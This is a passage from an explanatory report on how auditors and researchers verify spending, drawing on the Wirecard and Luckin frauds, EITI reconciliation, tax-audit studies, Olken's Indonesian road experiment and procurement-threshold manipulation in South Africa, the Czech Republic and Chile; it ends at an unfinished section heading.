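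Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG's investigators had requested, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The documents concerned a €50 million payment, and he denied any part in the wider fraud. A Munich court later declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated assets. The court didn't need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged, BTW Media reported.

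A dishonest firm could use the same methods to hide spending. If managers control how auditors contact a supplier, they can forge a reply confirming that the firm owes nothing as easily as they can forge a bank's confirmation of a deposit.

Standard setters have since tightened the rules on cash. AS 2310, which applies to American listed companies' financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to confirm cash held by outsiders or inspect the outsider's records directly. For private American firms, the AICPA (2026) announced in May that its auditing board had approved a similar requirement, with exceptions under certain conditions. Auditors need not apply it until periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations* (2026). The international board, the IAASB, is also revising ISA 505. It discussed a first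 full draft in September 2026 and plans to open a public consultation in February 2027, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). None of these changes requires auditors to write to suppliers with no recorded balance, so the changes will help auditors more in detecting invented cash than in detecting omitted purchases.

### Comparing both sides of a payment

Reconciliation means matching two independent records of the same flow and explaining every difference. A confirmation usually covers one balance at a time. In a two-sided reconciliation, the payer and the recipient each report a whole class of payments, and a third party compares the two lists.

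The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international scheme from the early 2000s, applies this idea to oil, gas and mining. Companies report the taxes, royalties and fees they paid to a government, and government agencies report what they received. An independent administrator compares the figures and asks both sides to explain any gap. In each participating country, a committee of officials, companies and campaigners decides which payments are large enough to include.

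Suppose a mining company reports paying $100 million in royalties and the ministry reports receiving $92 million. The administrator comparing the two reports finds that the company paid $5 million on 30 December, which the ministry recorded in January, and that a regional office left $2 million off its form. The remaining $1 million may be another clerical mistake, or it may have gone to an official's private account. Yearly totals can't show which, so the administrator needs payment dates, receipt numbers and bank details.

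The Nigerian branch of the initiative, NEITI, found a far larger gap in its audit of the oil and gas industry for 2013. Nigeria LNG, a gas exporter partly owned by the state oil company NNPC, had paid NNPC about $12.9 billion in dividends, interest and loan repayments between 2005 and 2013. NEITI found no evidence that NNPC had passed the money on to the Federation Account, from which Nigeria's federal, state and local governments share revenue. Comparing Nigeria LNG's payments with NNPC's receipts would have shown no gap, so NEITI also had to trace the money from NNPC to the Federation Account.

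Two records can also match and both be wrong. A company and an official who agree on a bribe will both leave it out of their records. If a mining company exaggerates its costs to reduce its tax bill, it will report paying the lower amount and the government will report receiving it. Reconciling the two reports tests whether the money arrived, but someone has to inspect the company's costs to test whether it paid enough.

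The administrator can only compare companies and agencies that take part, and the same limit would apply to a reconciliation of a private firm's spending. The firm's ledger could match complete sales lists from twenty suppliers while a twenty-first supplier went unreported. A total from the bank helps reveal such omissions. If the bank's records show $50 million leaving the firm's accounts, and the suppliers, staff and tax authority together report receiving $47 million, the remaining $3 million must have gone to someone else.

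### Evidence from tax audits

Tax files contain the firm's own return, along with reports that employers, banks and customers send to the tax authority. The return comes from the same managers as the firm's ledger, so the two may agree only because the managers left the same item out of both. The reports from others are more independent. An outsider normally needs the firm's consent or a legal power to see either.

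Value-added tax can make hiding a purchase expensive. A business normally deducts the tax its suppliers charged from the tax it owes on its own sales. If the rate is 20% and managers hide a $1 million purchase, they must either give up the $200,000 deduction or claim it and create a mismatch between the tax return and the ledger. Auditors can look for this mismatch by comparing the tax claimed with the purchases recorded.

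Tax authorities use outsiders' reports on a much larger scale than auditors do, and researchers have measured the effect. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to some of the taxpayers, also chosen at random.

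The audits found that people understated their income by well under 1% where employers, banks and others reported it directly to the authority, and by roughly 40% where nobody else reported it. Outsiders reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%. Past audits and threatening letters made people report more of the income that nobody else reported, but had little effect on the rest, which people already reported almost in full.

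Self-employed people have more income of this kind and may be less honest than employees, but the researchers found that the type of income explained far more of the evasion than personal characteristics such as age and sex did. The 40% may be too low, since the auditors would have missed some cash income that left no trace.

American estimates follow the same pattern. The IRS defines the tax gap as the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. In October 2024 it projected a gap of $696 billion for the 2022 tax year, about 15% of the tax due. It also estimates how much individual income people misreport, grouped by how much others report to the IRS about that income. Those estimates cover 2014 to 2016, and the later projections build on them.

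| What the IRS receives from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial reports, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Substantial reports, no tax withheld | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' income, rents | 55% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of reporting as well as the Danish experiment does. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so an employee who leaves wages off a return has usually paid most of the tax already. The IRS raises its figures to allow for income its examiners probably missed, and that adjustment matters most where there is least outside evidence. Still, these factors don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1% and 55%.

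Both sets of results concern individuals, whereas Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied companies in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' tax returns with sales information from other sources and wrote to firms whose reported revenue looked too low. Firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, and when the letter gave a figure, they tended to match it. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

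If a firm adds $100,000 of sales after such a letter but also adds $96,000 of costs, its taxable profit rises by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the government collects an extra $1,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have collected if costs had stayed the same. The tax authority had good evidence about sales but much weaker evidence about costs, so firms could accept the correction to their sales and offset nearly all of it by reporting higher costs.

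Some of the added costs may have been genuine. A firm that hides sales has a reason to hide the related purchases too, so that its profit margin looks normal. But the firms reported these costs only after the authority challenged their sales, and someone would have to check the invoices and deliveries before accepting the costs.

The Ecuador result suggests that anyone verifying a firm's spending shouldn't treat one well-documented line as proof of the others. A supplier's records can show how much the firm bought from that supplier, but not what it bought elsewhere or what its staff did with the purchase. A cloud provider's records, for example, could show how much computing power an AI developer rented, but not how the developer used it. If a firm has promised to spend $10 million on safety equipment and suppliers confirm only $6 million, its managers may accept the lower figure and add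 $4 million of staff time to the same category. Payroll filings can confirm that the firm paid those people, but not which project they worked on.

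## Measuring what the money bought

Auditors can sometimes check spending without relying on paperwork by counting or measuring what the money bought, since a manager would find it much harder to fake a warehouse full of goods than to forge a delivery note.

### Counting stock and estimating costs

At a stock count, the firm's staff count the goods while the auditor watches and recounts some of them. To find goods missing from the stock list, the auditor has to start from the shelves rather than the list.

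A count can also expose unrecorded purchases if the firm records how many units it sells. Suppose a wholesaler starts the year with 10,000 boxes, records purchases of 50,000 and sells 48,000. It should have 12,000 left. If the auditor counts 15,000, the firm may have received 3,000 boxes that it never recorded buying. This test could catch omissions like CBI's if managers had not altered the sales records to match.

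Managers can mislead auditors by moving goods from one warehouse to another between counts, so auditors try to count the goods at every site on the same day. A count can't show who owns the goods or whether the firm has pledged them to more than one lender, as First Brands allegedly did.

An engineer can estimate what a road or building should have cost by measuring the quantity of each material in it, multiplying by market prices and adding the cost of labour. The verifier then compares this estimate with what the builder claims to have spent.

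### The Indonesian road experiment

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) used this method to test whether audits reduce theft. It studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A government programme funded by a World Bank loan paid for the work, and a typical village received about $8,800. In each village, an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers without a contractor. The team had to account for all the money, so it had to cover any theft with false costs in its report.

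Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. After villages had received their funding but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group that an audit was certain. He assigned audits by subdistrict, so that all the study villages in a subdistrict expected one or none did. Otherwise, officials in an unaudited village might have worried that auditors visiting their neighbours would come to them too. The audit group had 283 villages, and the other group had 325.

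Separately, he randomly assigned each village to one of three groups to test monitoring by residents. In the first group, the residents of each village received a total of 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings where the team explained its spending. In the second, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. The third group received neither invitations nor forms.

After construction, engineers dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres on each side, at random points along each road. They measured the sand, rocks and gravel in each hole and scaled up the amounts using the road's length and width. Surveyors obtained three to five prices for each material from people outside the village, and Olken used the median. To estimate labour costs, the surveyors asked workers what the project had paid them and which tasks villagers had done for free. Villagers did not know about the engineering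 survey until the surveyors arrived.

Some material always disappears during construction, for example when sand blows off a truck. Olken's team therefore built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything that went into them, and dug them up in the same way. For every 1.2 cubic metres of rock delivered, the engineers later found about 1 cubic metre.

If a road is 1,000 metres long and 3 metres wide, and the holes contain an average of 0.1 cubic metres of rock per square metre of road, the road contains 300 cubic metres of rock. Allowing for normal losses, the village must have bought about 360 cubic metres, which cost $3,600 at $10 per cubic metre. If the village reported buying 450 cubic metres for $4,500, then $900 is unexplained. Without the allowance for losses, the gap would have appeared to be $1,500.

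The same comparison for the whole imaginary road might look like this:

| Item | Village's report | Engineers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | $4,500 | $3,600 |
| Sand | $1,000 | $900 |
| Gravel | $1,000 | $800 |
| Unskilled labour | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **$8,500** | **$6,800** |

Olken defined missing expenditure as the natural logarithm of the reported amount minus the natural logarithm of the estimated amount:

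ln(8,500) − ln(6,800) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.22

He treats this as roughly 22% missing. The $1,700 gap is 20% of what the village reported and 25% of what the engineers estimated, so the logarithm gives a figure between the two.

Missing expenditure averaged about 24% across the study, but this figure depends heavily on the loss allowances. For instance, gravel seems to have slipped between the rocks, where engineers counted it as sand. Treating gravel and sand as one material lowers the average to 22%. Such errors matter less when comparing audited with unaudited villages, because they affect both groups.

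### What the audits changed

Missing expenditure on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with one. If audits had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken included related works such as drains and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points and the probability was about 3%. Under one alternative calculation, the reduction for roads alone was only 4.8 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that audits helped is fairly good, but the size of the effect is less certain.

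Villages reported prices close to the market rate even without audits. They inflated costs by exaggerating quantities, probably because anyone can check the price of gravel by asking a supplier, but checking how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up.

Most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat of being audited. Auditors visited some villages during construction and again afterwards, and others only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

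Even so, about a fifth of the money remained unexplained in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase made without proper competitive bidding. Such findings rarely prove theft, and few village officials were prosecuted.

The auditors also inspected the roads. Their scores for paperwork predicted how much money was missing, but their scores for physical quality did not, perhaps because an inspector walking along a road can't see how deep the rock goes.

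Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, and residents returned around 140 completed comment forms per meeting. But neither approach reduced total missing expenditure by more than about 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Invitations did reduce missing labour costs, by 14 to 22 points depending on the calculation. Workers had a personal reason to ask about wages, while everyone in the village shared the loss from a thinner road. Comment forms appeared to help when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did, perhaps because the heads gave them to their supporters.

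Audits may also have led officials to benefit from the project by getting their relatives hired, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in unaudited villages, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the project, so these are large increases. Officials might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard under scrutiny. Olken found some evidence against this, including that officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs, but did not consider the question settled.

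The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced missing expenditure by about $468. Olken warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors who returned year after year. Other experiments have tested how auditors' incentives affect their reports.

### Filming Luckin's coffee shops

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, listed its shares in New York in May 2019 and had about 4,500 shops by the end of that year. American regulators had no access to accounting documents in China, according to The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020), but anyone could sit in a Luckin shop and count the customers.

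On 31 January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters published an anonymous report accusing Luckin of fraud and announced that it had bet against the company's shares. They fell 11% that day, according to The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020).

The report *Luckin Coffee* (2020) describes how investigators used more than 1,500 full-time and part-time staff to film the collection counters at 620 shops from opening to closing and count the customers and the bags that delivery riders took. The investigators discarded any day with more than ten minutes of footage missing, which left 981 days of footage from individual shops, or 11,260 hours. Nearly half of their attempts failed, some because Luckin's staff asked them to leave.

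The films showed an average of 230 orders per shop per day. The investigators also collected 25,843 receipts, which showed an average of 1.14 items per order and a price of 9.97 yuan per item. Together, these figures implied sales of about 263 items per shop per day, while Luckin had reported 444 items at 11.2 yuan each for the third quarter of 2019.

Luckin's app numbered each order, so an investigator could estimate a shop's daily orders without filming by placing one order at opening and another at closing, then subtracting. But the report reproduces a notice telling managers that the numbers would skip at random from 23 November. The investigators tried both methods on 151 of the filmed days, and the order numbers gave a count 72% higher than the films did.

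Luckin denied the allegations, and another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company (Ding, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*, 2020). On 2 April, Luckin announced that its chief operating officer and several employees had fabricated transactions worth about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) (Fortune, 2020). In July, it said its 2019 revenue had been inflated by about 2.12 billion yuan, including 0.70 billion in the third quarter and 1.17 billion in the fourth (Luckin Coffee, *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation*, 2020).

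These admissions allow a rough test of the investigators' method:

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sales per shop, reported or forecast by Luckin | 4,973 yuan | about 5,840 yuan |
| Daily sales per shop, from films and receipts | 2,622 yuan | 2,622 yuan |
| False share of sales, from films and receipts | 47% | 55% |
| False share of sales, from Luckin's admission | about 46% | about 54% |

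The fourth-quarter figures use Luckin's sales forecast, and the last row estimates third-quarter sales from the company's reported sales per shop and number of shops. The match is very close, although some of it may be luck. The investigators filmed only from the fourth quarter onwards, so the third-quarter comparison assumes that shops had been about as busy a few months earlier. They supported that assumption with data on how many people used Luckin's app.

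The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Luckin with fraud in December 2020, and Luckin settled without admitting or denying the charges. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020), employees had created a fake operations database and altered accounting and bank records. An auditor could have compared those records with each other and missed the fraud, but the films did not depend on the records. Yet the SEC says the fraud was discovered during Luckin's annual external audit. The auditors may have looked harder because of the report, but the SEC's announcement does not mention it.

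The investigators also looked for invented spending. A market research firm had tracked Luckin's advertisements and valued them at list prices. Assuming that Luckin paid 8% of those prices, as it seemed to have done before, *Luckin Coffee* estimated that the company had overstated its third-quarter advertising costs by 158%. At 16%, the overstatement would be about 96%. Luckin later admitted inflating its total costs by 0.52 billion yuan that quarter, but did not say how much of this was advertising. The admission supported the finding that Luckin had inflated its costs, but the size of the estimate depended on a discount that outsiders had to guess.

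### Where measurement stops working

To measure a purchase physically, auditors need something to measure, a reasonable price to apply, and permission or an opportunity to get close to it. Some Indonesian villages had covered their roads with asphalt and refused to let engineers break it, so Olken had to leave them out of his results.

It also does not show who took the money. The holes in the roads could show that a village had paid for rock it did not use, but not whether the supplier, the project team or the village head had kept the difference. At Luckin, investigators had to review more than 550,000 documents and interview over 60 witnesses to find out who was responsible. They concluded that the former chief executive had also taken part, and that the money behind the fake sales had come through outside companies linked to employees or related parties.

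Services are harder to measure than goods because they often leave little behind. Even on the roads, labour was harder to check than materials. Estimates of missing labour costs varied about twice as much between villages as those for materials, partly because workers remembered different things or misunderstood the questions. Surveyors had to use their judgement to reconcile the answers.

Olken also needed to know how much work a person could do in a day. Official planning figures came from a 1970s work programme, and workers on his test roads were 50% to 700% faster, depending on the task. He reduced the test-road speeds by 20% because people may work harder when someone is watching. An auditor using the old figures could have accepted bills for many days that nobody worked.

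Research may leave no physical output from which a verifier can estimate the labour. Suppose a firm says it spent $5 million on 20 researchers for a year, and the only result is a ten-page report on an idea that failed. Five people might have produced the same report, or the 20 might have worked hard on a difficult problem. The result has no market price because nobody else sells it. An inspector can count the researchers and their laboratory equipment, much as someone could count an AI developer's chips and read its power meters, but needs timesheets, project files and interviews to find out which project the researchers were working on. The firm controls most of this evidence.

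## Finding contracts that were never put out to tender

Auditors have a better chance of finding out whether a contract was put out to tender when the buyer is a public body, because the law makes public bodies advertise their larger contracts and keep records of how they awarded them. Measuring the rock in a road doesn't show how the buyer chose the quarry, and even a correct ledger entry doesn't show whether other suppliers had a chance to offer a price.

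### What the law requires of public buyers

A tender is an open invitation to suppliers to compete for a contract under published rules. A direct award is a contract that a buyer gives to a chosen supplier without a tender. Procurement laws usually require a tender for contracts above a threshold value, and allow direct awards above it only for reasons listed in the law.

In the European Union, a public buyer must publish a contract notice when a contract's estimated value reaches a set threshold, as Chambers' *Department of Contracts announces lowered procurement thresholds* explains. National rules cover smaller purchases. For 2026 and 2027, the threshold is €140,000 when central government buys goods or services, €216,000 for other public authorities and €5,404,000 for construction work, according to Arthur Cox's *Public procurement thresholds for 2026-2027*. The European Commission set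 these figures in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (2025) and revises them every two years to match a World Trade Organization agreement. Auditors therefore have to check dates as well as values. A ministry's €141,000 purchase would have been below the €143,000 threshold in December 2025 but above the €140,000 threshold a month later.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, has similar thresholds. A buyer planning a direct award must usually publish a notice before signing, so that rival suppliers can object.

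Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, American federal agencies can generally buy things worth up to $15,000 without comparing quotes if the price is reasonable. Between $15,000 and $350,000, they can use simplified procedures, which still call for as much competition as is practical. Above $350,000, they need full and open competition or a legal exception.

| | EU | UK | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
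| Threshold for central government goods and services | €140,000, excluding VAT | about £135,000, including VAT | $350,000 for full competition |
| What the buyer publishes about a direct award | A notice after the award | Usually a notice before signing and another after | A written justification, usually within 14 days of the award |
| How long the buyer keeps the main records | At least three years from the award | Three years from signing | Six years after final payment |

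EU, UK and US rules all allow a direct award when only one supplier can do the work, for instance because it holds a patent, or when the need is too urgent for a tender. In the EU and UK, the urgency must come from events that the buyer could not have foreseen and did not cause. American agencies cannot justify a direct award by their own lack of planning. EU and UK buyers can also award a contract directly if a tender attracted no suitable bids.

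### What takes the place of these rules inside a private firm

These laws bind public buyers and some recipients of public money, but not private firms buying for themselves. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz point out in *Distortion by Audit* (2023), a study of public purchasing in Chile, that private firms are free to choose their suppliers. A firm may have good reasons to go back to the same supplier. Palguta (2016), who studied Czech procurement, notes that long relationships and reputation can help a firm get good quality when quality is hard to specify in a contract. He adds that a private firm's buyers answer to its owners and aren't spending public money.

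Many firms write their own purchasing rules. They often set an approval limit, so that a manager can sign for purchases up to, say, $50,000 but needs a director's signature above that. They may also require three quotes for larger purchases and make employees declare any interest in a supplier. Staff and suppliers can get round these rules much as officials get round procurement law. A manager can split a $90,000 order into two of $45,000, and a supplier can meet the three-quote rule by asking two friends to send in higher quotes.

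Funders can also set conditions. A lender may require the firm to deal with its owners' other companies only on market terms, which would cover a lease like the one between First Brands and its founder. When organisations spend US federal grants, they must follow federal purchasing standards, which include recording how they chose the supplier and why the price was acceptable. EU tender rules also cover certain construction contracts when public bodies pay for more than half of the work.

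An auditor can report the lack of a tender as a breach only if a rule required one. If a firm's policy lets the chief executive choose any supplier, a $10 million purchase without a second quote is not a breach. The auditor can still compare the price with market prices and find out who owns the supplier, but an outsider usually has no published notice to start from.

### Matching payments, contracts and notices

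To find contracts that were never put out to tender, an auditor of a public body can start with its payments, group them by supplier, and look for a contract covering each payment and a published notice for each contract. Starting from the body's list of contracts would miss any that its staff left off.

The auditor also compares the total paid with the contract's original value. If a council tenders a €100,000 cleaning contract and then keeps extending it until it has paid €400,000, other suppliers never had a chance to compete for most of the money. But a purchase without its own notice may still have been opened to competition. Many governments run framework agreements, under which a central agency holds the competition and other public bodies order from the winners. A hospital that buys its paper this way doesn't need to publish its own notice.

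The Shift News reported that Malta's state auditor found the Żebbuġ council had paid a street-sweeping contractor €37,367 in six months of 2025, although he had never won the tender and had no formal agreement with the council. The council's executive secretary said the original winner had transferred the business to his partner, but gave the auditors no documents to support this. There had been a tender, so an auditor who checked only for a notice could have passed the payments. The auditors found the problem by looking for a contract in the name of the person being paid.

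Some public bodies have to report their own breaches of procurement rules, and the auditor can test whether their reports are complete. Ireland's police force, An Garda Síochána, initially reported 22 non-competitive contracts, worth €3.1 million, that breached the rules. The state auditor checked the report and found suppliers missing from it. The force's revised list had 65 contracts worth €14.2 million, according to The Irish Times' *An Garda Síochána underreported its breaches of procurement rules* (2026).

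The force's contracts register would not have helped much in finding the rest. It had 19 entries with no value and 44 with no duration, although the force had told a parliamentary committee in June 2025 that its register project was complete. An auditor needs the value to tell whether a contract required a tender, and the duration to tell whether the force kept paying after the contract ended.

The state auditor also asked why the force had left some hotel bookings out of its reporting. The force had spent more than €25,000 at these hotels to accommodate officers during the 2024 Europa League final in Dublin. It replied that it had too little time for a procurement process and had asked all the available hotels in the city. Organisers choose the city and date of such a final long in advance, which weakens the argument about time, though the force may not have known how many officers it needed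 until it knew which teams would play. Asking all the available hotels also provides some competition, even if it doesn't satisfy the rules.

Public bodies in Nigeria must send their procurement records to the Bureau of Public Procurement, which checks them, within three months of the end of the financial year. The Code of Conduct Tribunal, a court that tries officials for ethical breaches such as false declarations of assets, awarded 52 contracts worth 52.2 million naira in 2023, and the state auditor found no evidence that it had sent the bureau the files, allAfrica reported. The tribunal blamed the officer responsible, but the auditor rejected this explanation and recommended that the tribunal account for the money and return it to the treasury.

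This doesn't show that the tribunal failed to invite competition. The contracts averaged about 1 million naira each, so some may have been small enough for a simpler procedure, and the tribunal may have had proper files that it never sent. The bureau could not check either possibility. The auditor also identified 29 payment vouchers worth 46.9 million naira that the tribunal's internal auditors had not reviewed before payment, and nine more, worth 9.4 million, without adequate supporting documents. To find out whether the tribunal's contracts went through a fair process, an auditor would have to ask the suppliers, and any losing bidders, what they had received and sent.

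### Seven livestreaming purchases in South Africa

Matching works less well against contract splitting, where a buyer divides one purchase into parts so that each falls below the value at which the law requires a tender. Each part can have its own contract, quotes and invoice. Auditors therefore total the payments to each supplier. They also total the payments for each kind of need, because a buyer can spread the parts among several suppliers. They then have to decide whether the parts were really one purchase.

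A senior official in South Africa's transport department made a protected disclosure, a report of suspected wrongdoing that the law shields from retaliation. The official alleged that the department had paid a company more than R10 million for livestreaming and other digital work since 2023 through repeated requests for quotations, keeping each payment below R500,000 to avoid a tender. In June 2026 the auditor-general accepted the procurement allegations for audit but declined to start a separate forensic investigation, according to The Citizen's *AG probes transport department digital contract allegations*. The company's director denied that the work had been split to avoid a tender and disputed the total, saying his company had earned between R1.2 million and R1.5 million a year. He said it answered individual requests but had no part in choosing the department's procurement method.

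By August the auditors had found seven purchases of livestreaming and related services, each made through a separate request for quotations. The Citizen's *Old tender tricks recycled as R6.8m transport department contracts questioned* reported that the winning quotes ranged from R830,000 to R997,050 and totalled R6.795 million. The official had pointed the auditors to the right kind of purchase but wrongly gave the limit as R500,000 in the disclosure. The auditors applied a Treasury instruction that sets the limit at R1 million and forbids deliberate splitting.

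The quotes were even closer to the limit than the range suggests. If the lowest was R830,000, the other six averaged about R994,000, and since none exceeded R997,050, each must have been at least about R980,000. Six separate events would be unlikely to cost almost exactly the same by chance, but the amounts alone don't prove that officials had divided one job, because suppliers who know that a department can't accept a quote above R1 million may price just below it.

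The department's own planning documents are stronger evidence. In its procurement plan for 2025–26, the department estimated that it would need R9.34 million of media services. The auditors concluded that it knew, or should have known, that the requirement was large enough to combine and put out to tender. They also found that it had paid the three suppliers R7.311 million in 2024–25 and R5.964 million in 2025–26, which suggested a recurring need. The total, R13.275 million, is nearly twice the value of the seven quotes, so the auditors recommended that the department work out how much more of its spending was irregular.

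The department denied deliberately splitting the work. It told the auditors that the requests were for different events and campaigns, each with its own timing and technical requirements, and that it had not known about them all in advance. It had removed the broader media item from its plan because its needs were changing. It also argued that adding up the quotes could not, by itself, prove deliberate splitting.

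The department is right about the last point, but a buyer can hold one tender without knowing the date of every event. It could invite suppliers to compete on a price per day of livestreaming and place orders as events came up. The department would have a better case if its records showed that each job needed skills or equipment that the others did not. The auditors classified the spending as irregular and said that splitting it had allowed the department to avoid a tender, but whether anyone intended this is still disputed. The department's acting head has since ordered the law firm Bowmans to investigate, according to The Citizen's *Transport department orders forensic probe into tender allegations*.

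The official, Esethu Hasane, also alleged that quotations rotated among three companies. Auditors can test such a claim by listing every company that quoted for each job, including the losers, and checking whether they take turns winning and whether they share owners, addresses or telephone numbers. South Africa's Special Investigating Unit had already reported cover quoting by companies in its 2021 inquiry into Covid purchases. In cover quoting, a firm submits a quote it expects to lose so that the buyer's file appears to show competition.

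### Contracts bunched just below a threshold

With data on thousands of contracts, researchers can detect statistically whether buyers are keeping contract values below the tender threshold. If buyers ignored the threshold, the number of contracts should change smoothly as values rise. An unusually large number just below it suggests that buyers are adjusting values to stay under it. A company could respond to any size-based rule in the same way. For example, an AI developer could divide a training run to keep each part below a reporting limit.

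A Czech reform in July 2006 introduced thresholds below which public buyers could invite at least five suppliers of their own choosing and ignore all others. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts bunched just below these thresholds, mainly in construction and services and less in goods.

In an earlier version of the study, Palguta explains the calculation. He sorted construction contracts awarded after the reform into bands CZK 250,000 (about $12,500) wide and drew a smooth curve through the number in each band, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold. The curve then gave an estimate of how many contracts those three bands would have held if the threshold had not existed. They held 581 more than that. He divided the excess by the average number expected in one band:

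581 ÷ 62 ≈ 9.4

The three bands should therefore have held roughly 190 contracts in total, but they held about 770. If the curve is right, about three-quarters of the construction contracts in that narrow range were there because of the threshold. An auditor who can check only a few files would do well to start with contracts in that range, although the calculation doesn't show which ones officials manipulated.

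Across construction, goods and services, the excess came to 1,364 contracts, or 11% of the 12,372 that buyers awarded through the new procedure by the end of 2010. Buyers might also favour round numbers, which could produce an excess at the same point without any manipulation, so Palguta repeated the calculation for each year. For construction, the figure was 2.9 in 2005, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 12.1 in 2007, the first full year of the reform. Buyers' preference for round numbers is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

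Officials could get below the threshold without splitting a contract. The rule applied to a project's anticipated value, which the buyer estimated before inviting bids, and bids could exceed the estimate. An official could therefore write down CZK 19.9 million for a job that everyone expected to cost CZK 23 million. To detect this, auditors should compare the estimate with the winning price and the final payments, and look for buyers whose estimates near the threshold are repeatedly too low.

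The usual check for links between officials and suppliers would have failed in some of these cases. Czech law allowed companies to issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, and nobody kept a list of the holders. Companies with bearer shares won almost 1,200 public contracts in the data, worth about $1 billion. An auditor could show that an official had invited the same company five times, but not whether a relative of the official owned it.

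Looking for contracts bunched just below the tender threshold also works only if the threshold stays the same. IACRC's *Red Flag*, part of a guide for corruption investigators, describes officials who raise the threshold, for example from $50,000 to $100,000, to award a larger contract without competition. A test for values just below $50,000 would miss that contract. Auditors should check who changed the threshold and which contracts were awarded soon afterwards.

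### Emergencies, single bids and the Chilean audits

Buyers can also avoid a tender by claiming a legal exception, such as an emergency. Auditors therefore count how often each buyer claims an emergency, and for which suppliers, and compare the date of each claim with the date when the need first appears in emails, budgets or expiring contracts. A flood can create an emergency, but the end of a cleaning contract usually doesn't if the buyer has known the expiry date for three years. Gerardino and colleagues point out, though, that almost any purchase becomes urgent if the buyer waits long enough.

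A tender that attracts only one bid needs a similar check. There may be only one capable supplier, or the buyer may have set a four-day deadline or copied the specification from a favoured supplier's brochure. The auditor can ask other suppliers why they didn't bid.

Auditors may make these problems worse, according to the Chilean study. Chile's state auditor, the Contraloría, used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to audit in 2011 and 2012. Bodies just above a cutoff were similar to those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The researchers compared the two groups' new purchases in the year of the audit.

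Public bodies just above the cutoff put 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through auctions, the Chilean term for open tenders, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. The government had been urging buyers to use auctions, and the Contraloría's leaders had expected audits to help, so the result surprised them. More than half of the increase in direct contracts was made under the emergency exception, which covered about 1% of spending below the cutoff and 4 to 5 percentage points more above it.

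These are the effects of crossing the cutoff. Crossing it led to an audit for only some of the bodies, so the effect of an actual audit was probably larger, but the data are too imprecise to show by how much. The effect was about half as large in the following year.

The researchers thought that buyers were learning what auditors check. To test this, they arranged for the Contraloría to record every check it made on 105 contracts in 2015:

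| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | about 51 | about 19 |
| Infractions found | about 4.5 | about 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auditors found about 9 infractions per 100 checks in both auctions and direct purchases, so auctions were no more error-prone at each step, but they had more steps to check. The gaps in checks and infractions barely changed when the researchers controlled for the size and type of purchase. Most of the extra checks concerned how the buyer chose the supplier. An official running an auction had to publish criteria, score every bid and meet deadlines, and could get any of these wrong, while one buying directly could avoid most of these steps by writing a justification.

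In a 2021 survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% thought the consequences of such infractions would be at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. The officers worried more about reprimands, extra work and damage to their careers than about dismissal or criminal penalties, which few expected.

The researchers also considered whether audited bodies expected not to be audited again soon, or were too busy with the auditors to run auctions. Neither explanation fits well, because bodies above the cutoff were no less likely to be audited again the next year, and the officers surveyed typically spent only about five hours on an audit.

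An audit report that counts infractions therefore tends to make a department that tenders its contracts look worse than one that avoids tenders. *Distortion by Audit* suggests sampling more direct contracts or examining the reason for each one more closely. The second change seems particularly useful because having a valid reason to avoid competition matters more than filling in the form correctly.

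### Why an untendered contract is not proof of loss

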